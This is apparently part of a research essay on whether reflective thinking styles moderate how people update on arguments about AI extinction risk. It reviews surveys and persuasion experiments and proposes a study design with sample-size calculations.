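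| How much likelier the argument is if the conclusion is true | New probability, starting from 1% | New probability, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 1% | 10% |
| 3 times | 3% | 25% |
| 10 times | 9% | 53% |
| 30 times | 23% | 77% |

Two people who start with different views can respond perfectly to the same argument and still disagree widely afterwards. Researchers therefore need to know each person's initial view. They also need to compare reactions to strong and weak arguments, because someone who is moved equally by both is persuadable but isn't responding to their quality.

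Cacioppo and Petty studied need for cognition by giving some people strong arguments for a proposal and others weak arguments for the same proposal. The quality of the arguments made more difference to people who enjoy thinking. Frederick's summary of this research gives no effect size. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, did not reproduce the finding in 2016, but Petty and two colleagues did so a year later with a revised procedure.

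Even if the finding holds, people high in need for cognition may be no easier to persuade than others. Suppose a strong argument raises their agreement by 20 points and a weak one by none, while either argument raises other people's agreement by 10. Averaged over the two arguments, both groups move by 10 points. Whether need for cognition predicts concern about AI then depends on the quality of the arguments people encounter, so a researcher who thinks the case for AI risk is weak would expect the opposite correlation from one who thinks it is strong.

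The obvious test of an actively open-minded thinking scale is whether people who say that beliefs should change actually change theirs. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) developed a suitable method in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. The researchers disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, so they needed a measure of rigidity they all accepted. They listed 44, including self-reports of traits such as intellectual humility, and agreed unanimously only on how much people update their beliefs when they see evidence.

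In two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. One statement was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its conservative counterpart that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants then read that university research supported the statement, and rated it again. In the first study, 58% to 68% of people, depending on the topic, moved towards the evidence, while 18% to 25% moved away from it.

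Politics had little effect on how much people updated. Across both studies, people one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less on a scale from -100 to 100. Stable differences between people accounted for about a quarter of the variation, so some people seem to update more than others. But a person's reaction to a single statement is a poor measure of how much they generally update. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would require about 12 statements, and participants rated only three or four.

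Bowes and colleagues did not measure actively open-minded thinking, and no study with this design appears to have done so. Adding the questionnaire would show whether people who say beliefs should be revised are more likely to revise their own. This is in doubt because scores on the questionnaire don't predict who avoids myside bias.

Even this method would not fully measure whether people follow an argument. It counts more movement as more openness, so the highest score goes to someone who jumps from 0 to 100 after reading one report of a study. It also has no weak version of the evidence for comparison. Some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted, and those who began near 100 had little room to rise. The findings they read came from universities, so their reactions also depended on how much they trusted universities. A person could trust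 such findings and still be unmoved by a theoretical argument about AI.

### Refusing to be argued into things

Some people understand an argument, can't find anything wrong with it, and still don't change their minds. The blogger Scott Alexander defended them in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, later reposted on Slate Star Codex). The essay begins with a friend's complaint that many people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander at first agreed, but decided a few hours later that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea.

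Alexander's reason came from reading fringe history when young. Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This stopped only when Alexander read other fringe authors who were almost as persuasive. Their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong, however convincing they sounded. Alexander decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe and ignore further arguments on the subject.

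In terms of Bayes' rule, Alexander's point is that an argument gives no reason to change one's mind if a false one would have sounded equally good. The first row of the table above shows this case, in which the probability doesn't change. On this view, most people are right not to accept arguments for things that sound weird, because otherwise a clever salesman or politician could talk them into anything.

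People who debate a question for years also keep the arguments that persuade best and drop the rest, so a convincing argument becomes weaker evidence for its conclusion. Suppose a typical argument for a false conclusion has a 10% chance of convincing a reader. If supporters try 20 independent arguments, the chance that at least one would convince the reader is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Even if supporters of a true conclusion are certain to find a convincing argument, the reader is only about 1.1 times likelier to meet one when the conclusion is true. A reader who initially gave the conclusion a 1% chance should barely raise that estimate. Supporters have been refining the case for AI risk for two decades, which is a good reason for caution, but critics have had time to refine their arguments too.

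In the same essay, Alexander grants a point in favor of taking ideas seriously, which is that only people who never learn to distrust arguments can discover that something everyone believes is wrong and make others willing to consider that possibility. If everyone ignored strange arguments, a society would never correct its mistakes.

Deferring to respectable opinion can also be disastrous. A law student who commented on the essay cited Buck v. Bell, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation with only one dissent, to show that clever arguments can lead people badly astray. The student wrote that almost everyone involved had very convincing arguments for sterilisation. But eminent judges and scientists also supported it, so someone who ignored the arguments and trusted the authorities would have made the same mistake.

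What sounds weird also depends on a person's surroundings. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Someone in a community that expects AI to end the world could use the same defence to ignore every argument that it won't. AI also has no equivalent of the professors of archaeology, since leading researchers disagree. Deciding which of them to trust requires some judgement of their arguments.

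People who are better at spotting bad arguments have more reason to be moved by the arguments they find convincing. Suppose two readers both find 90% of sound arguments convincing, but the first is also convinced by 60% of unsound ones and the second by 9%. Finding an argument convincing should multiply the first reader's odds that it is sound by 1.5, and the second reader's by 10. Alexander similarly suggests that taking ideas seriously is safest for very clever people, and should be the last reasoning skill anyone learns.

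People who score high on cognitive reflection might trust an argument that has survived careful checking, or they might still distrust it because they have learned how often plausible reasoning goes wrong. Two people with the same high score on actively open-minded thinking could also differ. One may think that open-mindedness requires taking the argument for AI catastrophe seriously, while the other thinks it requires counting the failure of earlier arguments for doom as evidence against this one.

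Dolan reports that, in the study of true and false conspiracy theories, people high in actively open-minded thinking were less inclined to either extreme trust in government or extreme distrust of the establishment. This is a little evidence that they don't simply defer to authority or simply defy it, at least when they judge past events.

### What reflective philosophers believe

If reflective people followed arguments wherever they led, they might hold stranger views than others in fields where clever arguments for strange views are common, such as philosophy. *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* reports two studies in which a total of 1,299 philosophers and laypeople gave their views on 19 philosophical questions. Participants without graduate training in philosophy got versions without jargon.

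In the first study, which used the original CRT, 28% of participants had seen the questions before, and this familiarity often predicted their philosophical views better than their scores did. Byrd therefore added the 14 newer questions to the second study, which had 705 participants. Scores on the newer questions were clearly related to eight of the 19 views. The table shows which relationships remained after controlling for logical skill, numeracy, philosophical training, personality, age and gender, and after controlling reflection and actively open-minded thinking for each other.

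| View | r with reflection | Reflection still predicts it | Actively open-minded thinking predicts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| God does not exist | 0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| The mind is physical | 0.29 | No | Yes |
| Politics should favour equality over liberty | 0.24 | No | No |
| Science reveals the fundamental nature of the world | 0.23 | Yes | Yes |
| What thoughts are about depends partly on the outside world | 0.22 | No | No |
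| It is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person, not five | 0.19 | No | Yes |
| A name can be meaningful even if nothing it names exists | 0.17 | Yes | Yes |
| Psychology, not the body, makes someone the same person over time | 0.17 | No | No |

Reflection still predicted only three of the eight views, while actively open-minded thinking predicted five.

But the controls may have hidden real effects. Byrd entered right answers and tempting wrong answers into the model as separate predictors, although together they made up an average of 13.7 of the 14 answers. A person's score on one therefore almost determines their score on the other, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression, and either can look unimportant for that reason alone. Controlling for logical skill and open-minded thinking may also remove part of what it takes to follow an argument.

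People who scored high on reflection did not tend to hold the views one would expect of people who follow arguments to strange conclusions. Consequentialism, the theory that only the results of an action make it right or wrong, is a good test because short arguments lead from it to conclusions that many people find repugnant. Its correlation with reflection was 0.00. High scorers were only slightly more likely to believe that abstract objects such as numbers exist (0.09). The strongest correlation was with doubt about God, which resembles the tendency of reflective people to doubt the paranormal.

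However, the participants reported their conclusions but not how they reached them. Philosophers usually know the best arguments on both sides of such questions and still disagree, so someone who rejects consequentialism may have followed a better argument against it.

### Rejecting a premise and refusing to follow

People who reject the conclusion about AI may have followed the argument but disagreed with one of its steps. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and why. It sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

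| Reason for disagreeing | Share | What the person disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% | The priority of AI risk |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | The conclusion itself |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | The timing |
| People will control AI | 9% | That control is difficult |
| AI will bring benefits | 9% | Often the balance of good and harm |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% | That AI could gain the necessary abilities |
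| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | The conclusion's credibility |

Someone who says that people will always control AI rejects Carlsmith's premise that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Many of these people thought that AI can only do what its programmers tell it to. They may know little about how AI works, but they disagree with a specific step in the argument. One person admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why nobody could just switch off the computer. That is a reasonable question about the argument, and an answer might change the person's mind.

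Few people gave the strangeness of the idea as their reason, and only about ten of the 342 mentioned science fiction. Adding everyone who said AI will not cause extinction brings the total to at most 26%, but some of them had other reasons too. At least one person took an outside view, pointing out that they had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and that we were still here 39 years later.

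Rethink Priorities warns that people may invent reasons for a reaction they can't explain. Someone who found the statement absurd could have written that climate change is more urgent because that objection seemed more respectable. The 26% is therefore not a reliable upper limit on how many people refused to follow the argument.

In their podcast study, Koçak and colleagues examined the reasoning of people who know the subject better. They used language models to find 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI in almost 500 episodes, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs to find the points on which each disagreement depended.

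On average, 40% of these points were causal claims, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about facts and 11% were about values. Forecasts made up only 11% of the premises, so they accounted for more than twice their share of the disagreement.

Both sides reasoned in several steps. Across all the AI topics in the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.9 premises and optimistic ones on 5.5. The optimists may use the outside view as one of their steps. LeCun argued that every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures, and concluded that people can manage the dangers of AI. Yampolskiy replied, in effect, that this pattern is not reassuring, because people would get no second chance after extinction. They disagreed about whether the past cases were similar enough to AI to support LeCun's conclusion.

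But the method of Koçak and colleagues would make almost anyone appear to follow arguments. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, and the language models filled in premises that would make the speaker coherent. A guest who dismissed AI risk on instinct could therefore have been credited with a reasoned argument. Podcast guests also like explaining their views, so they may reason more explicitly than the public does.

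### What a direct scale would have to ask

A direct measure would have to separate how likely people think an argument's premises are from how they reason from those premises. Researchers could ask participants for the probability of the conclusion, show them the argument, ask how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true, and then ask about the conclusion again. To keep the arithmetic simple, both questions about the conclusion should cover only a catastrophe that happens in the way the argument describes, because one could also happen in other ways.

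Multiplying the premises gives the probability that the person's own answers imply. The weight they give to the argument is then:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (implied probability − first estimate)

A weight of 1 means the person moved all the way to the implied probability, and 0 means they didn't move. The next table applies the formula to three imaginary people who read an argument with four premises.

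| Person | Each premise | Implied probability | First estimate | Final estimate | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 80% | 41% | 1% | 33% | 0.8 |
| Ben | 80% | 41% | 1% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Cora | 20% | 0.16% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.8 |

Ben and Cora both end up thinking catastrophe is unlikely, so an ordinary survey would group them together. Cora follows the argument as closely as Ana does but disagrees with its premises. Ben accepts the premises but keeps most of his original doubt, perhaps because he distrusts long arguments.

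The formula is unreliable when the implied probability is close to the first estimate, because tiny changes then produce very large weights. People might also lower the probabilities they give the premises to match a conclusion they have already rejected. Asking about each premise separately, before showing people the conclusion, would make this harder.

People can give a high weight to a bad argument, so the scale would need arguments of different quality. Researchers could take them from disputes that have since been settled, with the names disguised. The idea that continents drift sounded strange and turned out to be true, while Velikovsky's theories persuaded many readers and were false. Some arguments should also contain a deliberate mistake. A person who gives sound arguments a weight of 0.8 and flawed ones 0.2 is following arguments well, while a person who gives both 0.8 is easy to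 persuade.

The scale would also need statements about when to trust arguments. People could say whether they agree that they should move towards a conclusion that sounds absurd if they can't find a flaw in the argument for it, and that the record of similar predictions is a better guide than a long chain of reasoning. Some statements should favour arguments and others track records, so that a habit of agreeing doesn't affect the score. Most of the examples should have nothing to do with AI, so that people's existing views about it don't influence their answers.

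## Experiments that give people arguments about AI risk

In experiments, headlines, articles and talks about AI catastrophe usually make people slightly more concerned. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether scores on the CRT, need for cognition or actively open-minded thinking moderate this effect (change its size). The closest study tested whether need for cognition moderated the effect of warnings about health chatbots.

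### Headlines, articles and videos

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to see five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to see no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets of headlines would differ in content but not in writing style.

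Participants then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. The existential headlines raised ratings of existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. That rise is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6% or 7% on the five-point scale.

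Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that this question might be mixing how likely a problem is with how large its impact would be, so someone could give a higher rating without thinking a catastrophe more probable. The later experiments included separate questions about likelihood and impact. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, and found no consistent sign of this. They report no moderation by cognitive style and no follow-up.

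Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, found a larger change after showing 500 people news articles or videos. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. But the study had no comparison group, so part of the rise may have come from people guessing what the researcher hoped to find. Estimates rose about three points more among people with a bachelor's degree than among people with other levels of education. Those other levels presumably included higher degrees, so the result does not show that more education makes people easier to persuade.

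Some studies ask people how much their views have changed instead of measuring those views twice. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic AI risks after about three minutes of reading. People who have just read a warning can easily tell which answer the researcher expects.

Campaigners have also tested messages about AI, usually to find out which ones make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest that people in AI safety are unusual because reminders of death don't put them off. If so, tolerance for frightening subjects could affect who gets involved in AI safety, and none of the three cognitive-style scales measures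 it. Trippenbach and colleagues also conclude that logical arguments about AI risk fail with most people, but a theme can fail to mobilise people who accept the argument behind it.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a more successful message, which moves from current problems such as jobs and privacy to a future catastrophe. The message appealed to conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups. Because it combines several concerns, its appeal doesn't show whether anyone accepted the argument about catastrophe.

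### A talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience before and after an hour-long event in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, took about 13 minutes to summarise the argument for that risk. Kestin then raised counterarguments and questions for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average probability they gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% gave the same answer twice. The share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The change in probability depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

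| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

Familiarity with the argument was not significantly correlated with people's first estimates. If the argument had already moved the people who knew it, they should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. However, the newcomers may have been unusually worried to begin with, since they chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

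The study had no control group or later follow-up, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares did not measure cognitive style, and the results could have been misleading if they had. Effective altruists score high on need for cognition and have usually heard the argument before. In an audience with many of them, high scorers might change their views less, even if they had found the argument more convincing than others did when they first heard it.

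### Arguments with steps

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports informal polls from 2024 that came closer to testing whether people follow arguments. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, said whether they understood it and how compelling they found it, and estimated the chance again.

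In the main poll of 500 participants, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same.

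One of the eleven arguments was a dummy claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates but third for how compelling people found it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post pointed out that people could find it compelling as an argument about music without thinking it had anything to do with extinction. Asking people how compelling they find an argument is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their beliefs. The rankings are also unreliable, because only about 45 people read each argument.

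The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It included 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. Participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so many people who deferred to the experts would have lowered their estimates.

Field had AI experts read a longer text, either a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Before and after reading, they rated nine statements, including that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Concern rose slightly, but not significantly.

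Field suggests that the experts held firm worldviews that were hard to change. However, only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, far larger than a few minutes of reading usually produces.

Neither AI Impacts nor Field reports measuring any of the three cognitive styles.

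### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike a fixed text, a chatbot can answer a person's own objections. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Mikhail Samin, 2025) introduced a chatbot that argues that AI could kill everyone. On a scale that ran up to "Completely changed my mind", the first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. Ratings were optional, and nobody measured users' beliefs before and after. One critic also found that the chatbot had invented a quotation and a statistic.

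Researchers have run much better experiments on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with a chatbot changed the views of UK adults 41% to 52% more than a static message did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained. A study of AI risk could use the same kind of follow-up, along with a comparison group that talks to an AI about a neutral subject, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

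But a chatbot can persuade people without giving them good reasons. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, arguments packed with facts and evidence were the most persuasive, but the more information they contained, the less accurate they tended to be. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. If reflective people changed their views more than others after talking to a chatbot about AI risk, we would still need to know whether they resisted its bad arguments.

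Conversations make it harder to compare people, too. Someone who enjoys thinking may ask more questions, so the chatbot will give them more arguments. A fixed text avoids this problem because everyone reads the same thing.

### The experiment that measured need for cognition

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or one of four more detailed sets of warnings about chatbots. Everyone then looked at sample conversations about health. The detailed warnings lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations on average, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them.

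Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw the detailed warnings were less confident than those who saw only the disclaimer. The extra information may have confused them, but the experiment doesn't show why they were less confident. It also doesn't show whether need for cognition would affect how people respond to an argument about extinction, because the warnings described present-day faults that few people would find strange. Participants filled in the need-for-cognition scale after seeing the warnings, so the warnings could have affected their answers.

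### What a larger shift would mean

A headline states a conclusion without the argument for it. Readers might become more concerned without judging any argument, either because the headline reminds them of the danger or because they assume a newspaper wouldn't print it without good reason.

Warnings from authorities can also raise concern without people assessing the arguments. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares warnings from AI insiders to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A sensible passenger would be alarmed without hearing the engineering details. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* describes two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research, partly by convincing people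 that scientists agreed. People who score high on actively open-minded thinking tend to trust scientists more, so if an expert warning raised their concern more than other people's, trust would be the obvious explanation.

Even with a full argument, high scorers might change their estimates of AI risk more just because more of them read it carefully enough to understand it. Suppose the argument raises the estimate of everyone who understands it by ten percentage points and has no effect on anyone else. If 80% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers understand it, high scorers' estimates will rise by eight points on average and low scorers' by five. Cognitive style would appear to change how people respond to the argument, although everyone who understood it responded in the same way.

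Results can also depend on whether researchers measure changes in percentage points or in odds. A rise from 1% to 3% is smaller in percentage points than a rise from 30% to 50% (2 versus 20), but it is a larger change in odds, which roughly triple in the first case and a little more than double in the second. If high scorers start with lower estimates, the two measures could lead to opposite conclusions about which group changed its estimates more, so researchers should report both.

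### A design that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would randomly assign people to read one of five texts of equal length: a strong or a weak argument for AI risk, a strong or a weak argument against it, or a neutral text on a topic such as AI and music. None of the texts should name experts or give probabilities, because people could defer to them instead of judging the argument.

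The strong argument for risk could use four steps from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*: people will build AI systems that pursue goals, they will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, they will make the systems very capable, and AI will therefore end up controlling the future. The weak argument could reach the same conclusion from the fact that machines often break down, which is no reason to expect them to take control. Before the experiment, people who worry about AI and people who don't should both rate the strength of the arguments in each draft pair, and the researchers should keep only the pairs in which both groups agree on which argument is stronger.

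At least a week before the reading, participants would take the CRT and the CRT-2 and fill in the full questionnaires on need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking. They would also take short tests of vocabulary and numeracy, and say whether they had already encountered arguments about AI catastrophe. In the same session they would estimate the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and, separately, say how worried they were about it. The delay would make it harder to remember and repeat their answers.

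After reading the argument, participants would answer the probability and worry questions again, then take a comprehension test with right and wrong answers, such as identifying which claim the argument depends on. A test is better than asking whether they understood, because people can misjudge their own understanding. The researchers would repeat both questions a month later.

The table shows how the estimates of high scorers should change compared with those of low scorers.

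| Prediction | Strong argument for risk | Weak argument for risk | Strong argument against | Weak argument against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflective people follow arguments | Rise more | Rise less | Fall more | Fall less |
| Reflective people distrust alarming claims | Rise less | Rise less | Fall at least as much | Fall at least as much |
| Cognitive style has little effect | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |

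If high scorers changed their views more than other people after all four arguments, they would simply be easier to persuade. If they changed their views less after all four, they might have learned to distrust clever arguments in general, as Scott Alexander recommends. A strong argument might also raise high scorers' estimates of the risk without making them more worried, so researchers should analyse estimates and worry separately.

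Better comprehension alone could produce the result in the first row of the table. Dropping everyone who fails the comprehension test would leave low scorers who are unusually attentive. A second experiment could instead help half the participants by explaining their mistakes and letting them try again before they give their new estimates. If the gap between high and low scorers were smaller among those who got help, comprehension would explain at least part of the gap.

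### Why moderation needs so many people

Suppose an argument raises concern by 0.25 standard deviations on average. If half the participants read it and half read a neutral text, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect is:

N = 4 × (2.80 ÷ b)²

Here b is 0.25, so the study needs about 500 people. The same formula works for moderation, but b is then how much the effect grows with each standard deviation of the trait. That amount is usually much smaller than the average effect, so the study has to be much larger.

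| What researchers want to detect | b | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An average effect of 0.25 | 0.25 | 500 |
| An effect of 0.35 in people one standard deviation above average on the trait, and 0.15 in those one below | 0.10 | 3,100 |
| An effect of 0.30 in people one standard deviation above average, and 0.20 in those one below | 0.05 | 12,500 |

These figures assume that the scale measures the trait perfectly. To allow for random error, researchers have to divide the number of people by the scale's reliability. The three-item CRT had a reliability of 0.62 among the UCLA students, so 3,100 people becomes about 5,100.

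Existing experiments are too small for this. If Hoes and Gilardi divided participants evenly, their largest experiment had about 2,400 people in the existential-risk and control groups combined. Even with a perfect measure of cognitive style, they could have reliably detected moderation only if b was at least 0.11. Zhou and colleagues had only about 100 people who saw just the disclaimer, so b would have needed to be at least about 0.31, and they may well have overestimated the moderation they found.

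Measuring concern before the reading as well as after it reduces the required sample. If people's two answers would correlate at 0.8 without any argument, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variation in the second, and the experiment needs 64% fewer people. It would then need about 1,600 people in the strong-argument and weak-argument groups, or 4,000 across all five groups, to detect a b of 0.10 in the difference between the two arguments, using the CRT with the CRT-2. For a b of 0.05, it would need about 16,000 across all five.

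Researchers interested mainly in need for cognition could save money by inviting back only the top and bottom quarters of scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, this would cut the number of people who need to read a text by nearly half, although researchers would still have to screen about as many people. They would also learn nothing about people in the middle, who might not respond as the two extremes suggest.
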